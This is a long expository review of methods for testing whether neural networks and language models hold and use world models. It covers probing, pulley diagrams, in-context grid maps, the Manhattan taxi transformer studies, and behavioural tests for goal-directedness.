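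Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. The original network had learned the physics of a simulated supernova poorly, and the linear probe found little in it. But a fully fine-tuned copy predicted the energy with a typical error of about 18 per cent, so the fine-tuning must have supplied much of what the original lacked.

However, a probe on an unaltered network tests only whether information can be decoded from it. Internò and colleagues give good reason to think that the orbit network contained information about the force, but not that it could use that information. If training on forces discards information about distance, the network failed to reuse what it had already learned, even if nothing was missing at the start.

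The input may also have been a problem. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the network had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from those lists with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Later layers may contain a better map, which would explain how Internò and colleagues could read the force.

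Liu and colleagues then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, with noise added to keep errors from building up. Networks given only the last few positions came to represent forces, as Newton did, while those given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. A network that uses an ellipse would fail a test for gravity even though an ellipse is a good model of an orbit, so the inductive-bias probe can rule out only the world model that the investigator names.

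An investigator who fine-tunes a network on a new task should also fine-tune an untrained copy, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello, and train a small probe on the activations of the frozen pretrained network. With a language model, she can instead put the new task in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### Counting pulleys

Psychologists have long used pulley diagrams to test whether people reason about a machine by simulating it in their heads. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, adapted the method for language models by giving them each diagram as drawing code. The models had to judge each pulley system's *mechanical advantage*, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight (an advantage of 2 halves the force).

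| Study | Task | Average score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate the advantage, from 1 to 5 | 23–26% exactly right, depending on the model | 20% |
| 2 | Choose between a working system and the same parts scattered at random | 81% | 50% |
| 3 | Choose between a working system and a connected one that cannot lift the weight | 51% | 50% |

The first study tested Claude 3 Opus and three versions of GPT-4 on 810 diagrams. Some diagrams had extra pulleys that redirect the rope without changing the mechanical advantage, and the researchers added irrelevant code so that the models could not infer the answer from a diagram's length. The models' estimates rose with the number of working pulleys and hardly depended on rope thickness or ceiling height. After the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys and the other features, estimates rose with the true advantage only for GPT-4o. The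 models had identified the relevant parts and mostly counted them to estimate the advantage.

In the second study, both systems in a pair had the same number of pulleys, so the models could not find the right answer by counting. They still did well, scoring from 71 per cent for GPT-4o to 92 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4's explanation for one correct choice was that the working system had more pulleys, but both had three, so the explanation does not show how it reached the answer.

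In the third study, the broken systems looked orderly, and performance fell sharply. GPT-4o scored 55 per cent, slightly above chance, but its performance was not consistent between a pair and its mirror image. Success in the second study probably came from noticing that the broken systems were jumbled.

Robertson and Wolff tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The models could also have understood pulleys well but been unable to read the drawing, because a model has to compare coordinates scattered through the code to find out whether a rope holds up a weight. Describing the connections in words would help to show whether the problem was understanding pulleys or reading the drawing.

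### A map that goes unused

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, included a control of this kind. They arranged common words at random on a grid and gave language models a long random walk through it, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. They also arranged words in lines and gave the models a list of neighbouring pairs instead. After enough text, the distances between the words' activations came to match the distances in the layout. Because the arrangement was random, memorised facts about where the words belong can't explain the match, so the models had formed the map from the prompt alone.

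The simplest test of this map was to name a valid next step. Four open models, three sizes of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, did this reliably when they had to continue the walk immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and the answer came in a separate reply, although only a few formatting tokens separated the two. Their activations matched the layout about equally well in both cases.

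In a harder task, *adaptive world modelling*, the models had to apply a rule, such as "go two places down", to a new word instead of predicting the next step. Up to ten examples of the rule followed the walk. With a one-step rule, a model can guess any of the word's neighbours in the walk and be right about a third of the time on a grid and half the time on a line. This shortcut doesn't work for a two-step rule, because the walk never jumps that far. Accuracy was mostly low for all the rules, and reached at most about 40 per cent on the smaller grid.

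Lepori and colleagues looked for the cause in two ways:

- They gave the models each word's coordinates outright. Some models then scored above 75 per cent on the smaller grid, so they could learn the rules from examples.
- They measured the activations of the same words inside the examples of the rule. These matched the grid less well than the activations during the walk did, so the map had partly faded by the time the models needed it.

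Neither longer walks nor worked examples of the whole task helped. Lepori and colleagues call the maps largely "inert", meaning that researchers can decode them but the model does not use them to respond. They inferred this from poor performance, without editing the activations. Forty per cent accuracy on a two-step rule is far better than random guessing among 16 words, so some models must have used the grid to some extent.

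GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates. Later models may have closed some of this gap.

A network can succeed at a new task without a world model, as language models did by counting pulleys, and it can also fail despite having one. A failed test therefore needs its own controls. The investigator should first check that the network can do the task when given the structure, and then that the structure can still be read from the network's activations at the point where the task needs it. If both are true, she can edit the structure there and see whether the answer changes.

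### One concept, several tasks

People can describe and deliberately use some of their brain activity, such as a plan to go shopping, but not the adjustments that keep them upright. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses this contrast to introduce a study published that July. One neuroscience theory holds that information becomes available for deliberate use when it enters a shared "workspace" that many brain processes can read. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for a similar workspace in Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

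Its tool is the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations h changes the last layer's activations at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

Combining J with the weights that turn the last layer into word probabilities gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to mention France now or later. The researchers could then swap the amounts of "France" and "China" in the activations without changing anything else.

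Researchers tested reuse by making the same exchange in prompts that asked for different facts. When they replaced the concept "France" with "China", the model named China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, and it tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present.

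Some swaps involved things that were not in the prompt. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned last word "fight" for "light" changed an earlier word in the line from "coming" to "morning". This is a modest case of offline use, because a word the model had not yet written affected the words before it.

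Not every task used the shared representation. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model evidently represented the language in more than one form, so an edit that fails on one task may succeed on another.

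Removing the ten strongest of these directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, brought accuracy close to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step. It barely affected the model's ability to judge sentiment or answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps then held information that the workspace would otherwise hold.

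The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. It also provides limited evidence of a world model, because each task could still look up its answer in a separate store, as with the vector that turns countries into capitals. The tasks may therefore share only an item. To show that they share a structure, researchers would have to edit a relation, such as which countries border France, and find that the answers about routes and trade change to match.

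### Predicting what a change will do

An imagined change is the most direct test of offline use, and a simulated society provides one with a known answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. They saved games partway through, made a change such as destroying a city or adding to a treasury, and ran the game on both with and without it. Eleven language models read reports of the game so far and predicted the difference. The researchers scored the size of the predicted effects like this:

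score = 1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the true effects, ignoring signs)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 units and a model predicts 25, it gets the direction right but scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

| Model | Forecasting skill (0 = extending the trend) | Direction of effect correct | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 |
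| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 61% | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 |
| Sol with a game manual and tools | 0.37 | 76% | +0.13 |

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction correctly more than half the time, but all eleven would have done better on size by predicting no effect. Sol scored above zero with a manual and tools, so randomness in the game does not explain the poor size forecasts. Most models also shifted their forecasts about as much after a trivial change as after a real one, which suggests that they were partly reacting to the fact that something had changed.

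GLM-5.3 was the best forecaster, yet it did no better than chance at inferring the civilisations' hidden traits, such as aggression. Good forecasts can evidently come from extending trends. Li, Yu and colleagues also asked five models to predict the steps leading to an outcome. In 5 to 10 per cent of cases, the final answer beat a simple reference forecast but the steps did not. Sol's predictions of effects improved most when it wrote a small simulator program and the researchers ran it 50 times, but much of the world model was then in the program.

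Whether better prediction led to better decisions is less certain. Over 76 games, a fixed AI player scored higher on average with forecasts and advice from another model, but the margin of error included zero. In a shorter test with four advisers, adding their plans to the player's own options raised the score by 2.36 points, but only after trial runs to choose among the plans. Compared with plans the player had reviewed by itself, advice from Sol raised the score by 1.40 points and advice from Opus by 1.28, while advice from Kimi, a better forecaster than either, lowered it by 0.66. Sol and Opus were better at inferring hidden traits and predicting the direction of effects, which may explain their better advice, but four advisers are too few to establish that.

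## A worked case: the transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Manhattan's street plan is a much larger version of the four-junction town, with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets, counting each link from one junction to the next as a street. Researchers have applied most of the tests described so far to transformers trained on routes through it. One group concluded that one of these networks was far from having learned the street map, while another concluded that the same network contains a very accurate map but sometimes loses track of the current position.

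### Learning a city from turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, began with the start and end points of real taxi rides from early 2014. They built three sets of routes:

- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the two ends of a real ride.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million routes, computed after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic.
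- *Random walks*: 91 million routes that start at a random junction and take legal turns at random.

The researchers wrote each route as a line of tokens, with labels for the origin and destination, a series of compass directions such as N or SW, and an end marker. The tokens contained no coordinates or street names. The researchers trained a separate transformer with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on each set of routes.

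All three networks looked very good at first. Their top prediction was a legal move almost 100 per cent of the time. They produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new origin-destination pairs, and the shortest-path network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a map. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. Random guessing would fail more often in Manhattan, where a typical junction allows only two of the eight possible moves, but one legal move still reveals little about where a network places the taxi.

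### Same place, same continuations

Stricter tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. In a world with a finite number of states and fixed transitions, two routes that end in the same state allow the same continuations. If they end in different states, at least one continuation is legal after only one of them. Here a state is the taxi's current junction and its destination.

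The *compression* test checks whether a network treats two routes to the same state alike:

1. Pick a state and two different routes of equal length that lead to it.
2. Let the network generate 30 complete continuations after one route.
3. Present those continuations after the other route, and check that the network gives every move in them a probability above 1 per cent.
4. Fail the pair if even one move falls short.

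The *distinction* test starts from two different states. The researchers list short continuations that are legal from one state but not the other, and measure how many the network accepts only from the state where they are legal.

They also tested detours by replacing some of a network's chosen moves with random legal ones and checking whether it still completed a valid route.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, 1% of moves replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
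|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

In a harsher version, the researchers substituted the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced 75 per cent of its moves this way, the random-walk network completed 51 per cent of its routes.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) gives the study's best-known result, quoting Vafa as saying that closing 1 per cent of the streets cuts accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67. The closest figures in the paper are 69 per cent for random detours and 66 for the harsher kind. Both come from the shortest-path network and measure the effect of forced turns rather than closed streets. The random-walk network lost no accuracy when detours were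 forced at the same 1 per cent rate.

The compression test is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 70 moves contain 2,100 predictions in total. If each prediction independently had a one in 3,000 chance of falling short, only half of all pairs would pass, which is the random-walk network's score. Lowering the threshold from 1 per cent to one in a million raised that network's compression score to 0.99, but its distinction score fell to 0.11 because it also accepted many illegal continuations. Transformers can pass the test without this change. The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98, though the one trained on expert games scored 0.00.

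### A map with flyovers

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real junctions in place and followed each route from its origin, adding real streets where they fitted. When a route made an illegal move, their program added a made-up street in that direction, choosing the street that let the route continue legally for longest. The program limited how long a street could be and how many could leave a junction.

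The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To test whether occasional random errors could explain this, the researchers took correct routes and changed random moves in about one in five of them, which matched the share of the network's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these corrupted routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

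### Reading the junctions and the streets

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions.

To test decodability, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations at layer 18 over many visits to each junction and subtracted the average for all junctions, which gave each junction its own direction. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the junction whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6 per cent of the 4,497 junctions in the test rides, this method was right at least 90 per cent of the time. The origin and the turns determine the position, but a system has to work through the turns to find it. In the 2024 study, a probe for the current junction was right 99 per cent of the time on this network and 10 per cent of the time on an untrained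 one.

Relational match requires the streets as well. Beckmann and colleagues tested for them in two ways.

In the *steering test*, the researchers gave the network a minimal prompt and replaced its early activations with averages to remove information about any particular ride. They then added the direction for one junction, fed in a legal move, and recorded which junction's signal grew most. The correct next junction ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

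In the *probing test*, the researchers fitted one linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict the next junction's direction from the activations during ordinary rides. They kept a quarter of the starting junctions out of the probes' training data. At those junctions, the probes picked the right next junction out of 4,516 candidates 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.03 per cent after the researchers shuffled the answers.

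Another linear probe recovered the latitude and longitude of held-out junctions from their directions with an R² of 0.988, so a probe for "east" might do well by picking the location one block further east, without any record of a street. This shortcut does not explain the steering test as easily, because there the network itself turns a junction and a move into the next junction.

### Moving the taxi by hand

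Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi to test whether the network uses its internal representation of the taxi's position. Suppose the taxi is at junction X, just west of its goal, so the right move is east. Junction T is just north of the same goal, so the right move from there is south. In the network's activations at layer 11, the researchers subtracted the direction that represents X and added the one that represents T. If the network uses this representation to choose its moves, it should now choose south.

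With the edit, the model made the correct move in 93 per cent of 200 such scenes. It never made that move without an edit, and it made it 8 per cent of the time when the edit used the directions of random junctions. The researchers had chosen the strength of the edit using the same 200 scenes, which could have inflated the result, but they then tested the edit on all 24,877 suitable scenes. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0 to 56.9 per cent, and for 94 per cent of the junctions the edit worked in more than half of the scenes.

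Even if the network has only stored the right move for every pair of neighbouring junctions, those moves amount to a list of streets, which is what System 2 used to navigate the town. A single step cannot show whether the network combines streets into longer routes.

The way the network tracks the taxi is further evidence that it uses the streets. It mostly works from its own record of where the taxi has recently been, rather than adding up all the turns since the origin at every step. When the researchers erased the position signals from earlier points in rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current junction fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping only the most recent position brought it back to 60 per cent, and keeping the last six brought it to 91.7. Erasing the signals for past moves, or an unrelated part of the activations, made almost no difference. To get from the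 last junction to the present one, the network has to compute a transition by combining a position with a move.

### The goal compass

A list of streets is enough to make legal moves but not to reach a destination. The network contains a separate mechanism for reaching the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*.

They sorted points along many rides into 16 groups by the direction of the goal, after removing most of what identified the current junction. They averaged the activations in each group and combined the averages into two axes. With only four groups, the axes would be:

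north–south axis = average for north − average for south

east–west axis = average for east − average for west

The readings on the two axes together give an angle. On new rides, this angle was typically within about 18 degrees of the true direction of the goal, while random guesses would typically be off by 90.

The researchers then set the compass to a direction of their choice at every move. After up to 12 moves, the taxi had typically travelled within 18 degrees of that direction. When they removed the compass, the network's success rate on goals 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent, but over 99 per cent of its moves were still legal. Removing a random plane of the same size had no such effect. The junction signal therefore determines which moves are possible, and the network relies largely on the compass to choose among them.

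A compass is simpler than a planned route because it points towards the goal even if a river or a one-way street is in the way. Neither study found the network working out a route in advance. However, the network could produce more direct routes than its training suggests. By subtracting one direction from the activations, Beckmann and colleagues shortened its wandering routes from an average of 3.7 times the shortest possible length to 1.3 times, while the share that ended at the goal fell only from 95 to 89 per cent.

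### How a network with a map gets lost

If the network represents the streets and uses that representation, something else must cause its impossible routes. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to superposition. The network's 4,516 junction directions lie mostly within 244 dimensions, and each is on average only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. A signal for one junction therefore produces a false signal about 0.67 times as strong for the junction with the nearest direction.

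This is harmless as long as the true signal is strong. At a strength of 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals, the neighbour's reading is about 340, so random activity would have to add roughly 170 for the wrong junction to have the higher reading. At a strength of 244, the median in one group of failures, adding about 80 is enough.

Many of these slips are harmless because the network stores junctions with the same legal moves close together. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing*. The junctions fall into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91 per cent of their directions are closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses two junctions that both allow only north and east, its next move is still legal, and it can then use its record of earlier positions to correct the mistake.

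In their later work on Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that a network grouped boards by the moves they permit, and treated this as a shortcoming. The Manhattan network groups junctions in the same way, but it also has a detailed map, which the grouping makes more robust. The grouping also develops before the map. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through its training and found that it could predict the full set of legal moves at most junctions when only 9 per cent of the junctions could be read reliably from it.

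Serious failures occur when the signal for the true junction weakens further and the signal for a junction with different exits exceeds it, or when the signals for several wrong junctions together favour an illegal move. These failures are concentrated in situations that training rarely covered. The routes used for the 2024 map had a median of 32 moves between origin and goal, compared with nine for training routes. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the goal made up 0.1 per cent of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of those in these long ones, but accounted for 57 per cent of the departures from the street plan.

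To test this explanation, the researchers removed the random activity among the junction signals just before an illegal move, leaving the true signal alone. Depending on the type of failure, this eliminated between 63 and 90 per cent of the probability that the network had given to illegal moves. They also ran the original tests again while adding the direction of the taxi's true junction after every move:

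| Test | Unaided | With a stronger position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides with harsh detours that reach the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This comes close to the link between similarity and success that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require, since performance rose when the internal position matched the real one more closely. But the edit improved only the network's representation of the taxi's position and didn't change its map of the streets. Nobody has yet gradually distorted that map and measured the effect on the network's routes. The gains were also partial, since more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed even though the researchers were telling the network where the taxi was.

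The compression score measures something different from what its name suggests. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations correctly showed that both routes ended at the same junction. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the goal from at most four moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. A low score can therefore mean that the journeys were hard. A high score can also mislead, because two routes can lead to the same continuations when the network is equally wrong about both. An almost untrained network scored 0.40, although fewer than 2 per cent of its long rides stayed on the streets.

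The evidence is thinnest for the last two criteria, offline use and reuse. The steering test comes closest to showing offline use, because the network carried out a move from a junction that no ride had reached. However, the researchers started the process and measured only one step. Neither group gave the network a different kind of task, such as naming the junction opposite, so reuse is untested.

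### The same city, learned from other routes

Beckmann and colleagues ran their tests on five networks. Three are from the 2024 study, and two smaller ones come from later work on a different training method, *next-latent prediction*:

| Training | Junctions read reliably | Next junction by probe | Error when steering by compass | Long rides on real streets | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
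| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, next-latent | 99.9% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The shortest-path networks track the direction of the destination but have a poor map of the streets. They find the shortest route almost every time on familiar kinds of trip, but fail as soon as something pushes the taxi off course. A lack of training does not seem to be the reason, because the noisy shortest-path network has the same design as the large random-walk network and processed more tokens in total, though fewer distinct ones. Routes that always head for a goal leave out most of the turns a taxi could take at a junction, which random walks include.

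Probe results alone could have hidden this difference. A trained probe identified the taxi's current junction from the shortest-path network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy on new rides. But when the researchers edited the activations along the probe's directions to change the taxi's represented location, they succeeded in only about one scene in five.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* found the same contrast on small grids. The researchers deleted the activations for all past directions at successive layers. The network trained on random walks still completed loops of 4 to 12 moves perfectly when the deletion came at layer 8 or later, so by then it had combined the directions into a position. The networks trained on shortest paths depended on the directions at every layer, even after further training on partial random walks.

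Next-latent prediction tries to produce a compact state by design. A standard transformer can look back at any earlier token, so nothing forces it to summarise the past in one place. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a small second network during training. It takes the main network's final activations h at one position, together with the next token x, and has to predict the final activations at the next position:

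predicted h at step t + 1 = p(h at step t, x at step t + 1)

Training penalises errors in both this prediction and the prediction of the next token. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, h must contain all the information from the past that matters for predicting the future. For taxi routes, x is a move, so the second network has to learn something like the rule for how each move leads from one junction to the next.

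In their own Manhattan experiment, next-latent training raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under random detours from 85 to 95 per cent. Training a network to predict several moves ahead gave the same result on detours but not on compression. Beckmann and colleagues found that the next-latent network encoded streets best, and that its internal position was wrong less than half as often as in the comparable network. Oddly, the next-latent network did badly on their steering test, where the correct junction reached the top five for only 17.5 per cent of streets. They therefore treat success on that test as good evidence that a network encodes streets, but draw no conclusion from failure.

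Teoh and colleagues trained both small networks for six passes over the random walks, because they found that one pass, as in the 2024 study, was too few for performance to level off. Some of the original network's unreliability may therefore come from unfinished training.

### Which reading is right

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mean different things by "map". Vafa and colleagues define recovery by behaviour, so a network has recovered the street map if it accepts exactly the routes that the streets allow. The random-walk network has not recovered the map by that definition, and Beckmann and colleagues' findings do not change this.

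Incoherent routes don't show that the map inside the network is incoherent. MIT reported that the model worked "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city", but for the random-walk network, the decoding, steering and teleportation results together make that very hard to maintain. The control with corrupted routes doesn't answer this objection, because it ruled out errors scattered at random, and these errors are not random. When the network misplaces the taxi, it chooses a move that is legal somewhere else. The program that draws the map knows only the taxi's true position, so it has to draw that move as a street that doesn't exist. A network with a good internal map can therefore produce a drawing full of false streets if it loses track of where the taxi is.

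For the two shortest-path networks, the 2024 verdict holds up well. The tests ranked the networks correctly without examining their activations, and the only network with a near-perfect distinction score was the one later shown to have a good map. The tests also showed that near-perfect next moves don't guarantee reliability. A wrong turn is just as bad for a passenger when the network has an accurate street map but has lost track of its position. However, the tests can't identify why a network fails, which determines how to fix it. A network that hasn't learned the street map needs different training routes, while one that loses track of its position may need only longer ones.

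In their reanalysis, Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the network uses the coordinates that can be read from it so precisely. An untrained network already gave an R² of about 0.5, so part of that layout comes from the rides rather than from training. The compass shows that the network uses some spatial information, but the claim that it navigates by a map rests on junctions, streets and bearings, not on an internal picture of Manhattan.

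### From taxi routes to ordinary text

Beckmann and colleagues caution that their network's world has a finite number of states and that every move has one fixed result. This made the investigation possible, because they had a complete list of junctions and the true position at every step, and so could average the activations for each junction. Nobody has such a list for what a novel or a news report describes, and many of the events in them could have turned out differently.

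Ordinary text also differs from the taxi data. Every taxi route is correct, so predicting the data and matching the streets are the same task. Williams argues that predicting ordinary text and matching the world can be different tasks. People also write with a purpose, which makes their text more like the shortest paths than the random walks. If the comparison holds, language models should have good maps of things that people describe from many angles and something closer to a compass elsewhere.

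Language models also seem to show a gap between having a structure and using it well. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) reused a task from Lepori and colleagues, in which a model reads a random walk through a grid of words and then has to move two places from a new word. They put up to 32 solved examples before the question, each with its own walk and arrangement of words, so that the model couldn't copy an answer. Accuracy rose on every layout they tried. Lepori and colleagues had found no benefit from examples, but they used at most three, all with the same arrangement.

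Probes could read the grid equally well with and without the examples. But a probe fitted to activations produced with examples failed on those produced without them, so the model stored the grid in a different place in each case. Removing the grid from the activations also did more harm, relative to removing random directions, when there were examples. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that the examples moved an existing map to a place where later layers could read it. Their control does not rule out that removing other useful information would do as much harm.

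Other studies have found parts of what the taxi network has in language models. Qin and colleagues tested 14 kinds of relation between pairs of people or things, and found links between the pairs for all 14 in every model that could do the task. These links are more like streets than coordinates. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, copying activations from one spatial problem into a second shifted a model's answers towards the first problem's path, although the spatial information was patchy and short-lived.

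In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression score was 0.21. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that it had no coherent model of the seating. Given the Manhattan results, that score has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4's activations could help to decide between them, but they are not public.

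## Which criteria matter for claims about goals

The Manhattan network tracks the direction of its destination and usually gets there. Some people would say it has the goal of arriving, while others would call this a figure of speech. They may still agree about the network, because "it has a goal" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

### Four claims about one taxi

Suppose a network keeps driving its taxi to junction C in the four-junction town. Someone who says that it has the goal of reaching C could be making any of these claims:

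- *Fit*: the taxi reaches C more often than chance would explain.
- *Encoding*: an internal state stands for C as the destination, and changing that state sends the taxi elsewhere.
- *Evaluation*: the network predicts where its possible moves would lead, and chooses the one that best serves reaching C.
- *Persistence*: the same goal steers the taxi when the starting point, the wording of the task or the open streets change.

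| Claim | Criteria it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | None | A comparison with chance |
| Encoding | Decodability, for the goal | An edit to the goal state that redirects behaviour |
| Evaluation | Relational match, use, offline use | A ranking of predicted outcomes that decides the action |
| Persistence | Reuse across tasks, for the goal | Tests in which old habits would miss the goal |

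Fit concerns only what the system does, so it requires nothing inside. A thermostat's behaviour fits the goal of a warm room.

A system that has a goal must encode it in an internal state, but that state can be just a detector. A network could have one signal for each of four destinations and no record of the streets between them. The state must also steer the system's own actions, so reading the goal with a probe doesn't show that the system has it. A language model that reads a story about a jewel thief may well represent what the thief wants without doing anything to obtain the jewels.

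Only evaluation needs a world model. To compare two moves, the network has to represent where each one leads, which is relational match with transitions included. That structure has to affect the choice, and the network has to use it for moves it has not made, most of which it never will make. The network also has to rank the predicted outcomes, which it could fail to do even if it predicted perfectly where every move leads. None of the six criteria covers this ranking.

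Persistence doesn't depend on evaluation. A thermostat moved to another house still pursues the same temperature.

No claim about goals strictly requires success dependence, since an agent with a bad map can pursue a goal and fail. But if the taxi reaches C more often when we make its map more accurate, that is good evidence that the map guides the taxi.

### Models without goals, and goals without models

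The Othello network is a clear case of a world model without a goal. It represents the board and uses that representation to work out which moves are legal, but it learned from random games and does not favor winning moves. Training rewarded accurate prediction, but that does not make accurate prediction the network's goal. During training, the next move in the record was the same whatever the network predicted, so its predictions had no consequences that it could take into account.

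The opposite case is a system that steers without evaluating anything. The goal compass that Beckmann and colleagues found in the Manhattan network is an example. By the definitions above, it is strong evidence of encoding, because turning it redirects the taxi. But it is no evidence of evaluation, because a network could have both a compass and an excellent street map and still never use the map to predict what a turn would lead to three moves later.

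An investigator who finds a world model and a goal signal in the same network still has to show that the choice of action depends on both together.

### Taking the value out of the outcome

Psychologists face this problem with animals. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) summarises the distinction: goal-directed actions are selected by their outcomes, whereas habits are relatively insensitive to their outcomes' value. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did much to establish two tests that tell the two apart.

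The first is *outcome devaluation*. In a typical design, the experimenter:

1. trains a rat to press a lever for pellets and to pull a chain for sugar water;
2. makes one food unattractive somewhere else, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill of pellets;
3. returns the rat to the lever and chain, delivers no food at all, and counts presses and pulls.

A rat that now neglects the lever must be combining its knowledge that the lever brings pellets with its knowledge that it no longer wants them. If the food were not withheld, the rat could instead learn from new experience that pressing has become disappointing. Comparing its use of the lever and the chain shows whether the rat has merely become less active.

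The second test, *contingency degradation*, leaves the food attractive and breaks its link with the action:

contingency = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If pressing brings food half the time and not pressing never does, the contingency is 0.5. The experimenter then gives free food half the time when the rat doesn't press, which lowers the contingency to 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so a rat that presses out of habit should continue, while a rat that presses to get food has no reason to. The rat can discover the change only by experience, so this test involves some new learning.

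A language-model agent can be told about a change, which makes both tests easier to run and easier to spoil. Suppose developers reward an agent for collecting tokens in the town. From A, driving to B earns a blue token and driving to D a red one, each worth a point, and the agent has time for one trip. The developers then freeze its weights and announce a change:

| Announcement | Agent that weighs outcomes | Agent with a habit of visiting both |
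|---|---|---|
| None | B or D | B or D |
| Blue tokens are now worth nothing | D | B or D |
| Every taxi now gets a red token, wherever it goes | B, to have both | B or D |

The announcement must not mention junctions or driving, because a message like "Stop going to B" would only test whether the agent follows instructions. The investigator should score the first trip after the announcement and give no feedback, since a language model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. She should also ask the agent what a blue token is worth, because an agent that overlooked the announcement would look like one acting out of habit.

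Passing would be evidence that the agent's choice depends on the outcomes of its actions and their value. It would not require much of a world model, because the agent would only need to remember two links, from B to blue and from D to red. A harder version would place the tokens several moves away and close a street, so that the agent had to work out which token it could still reach.

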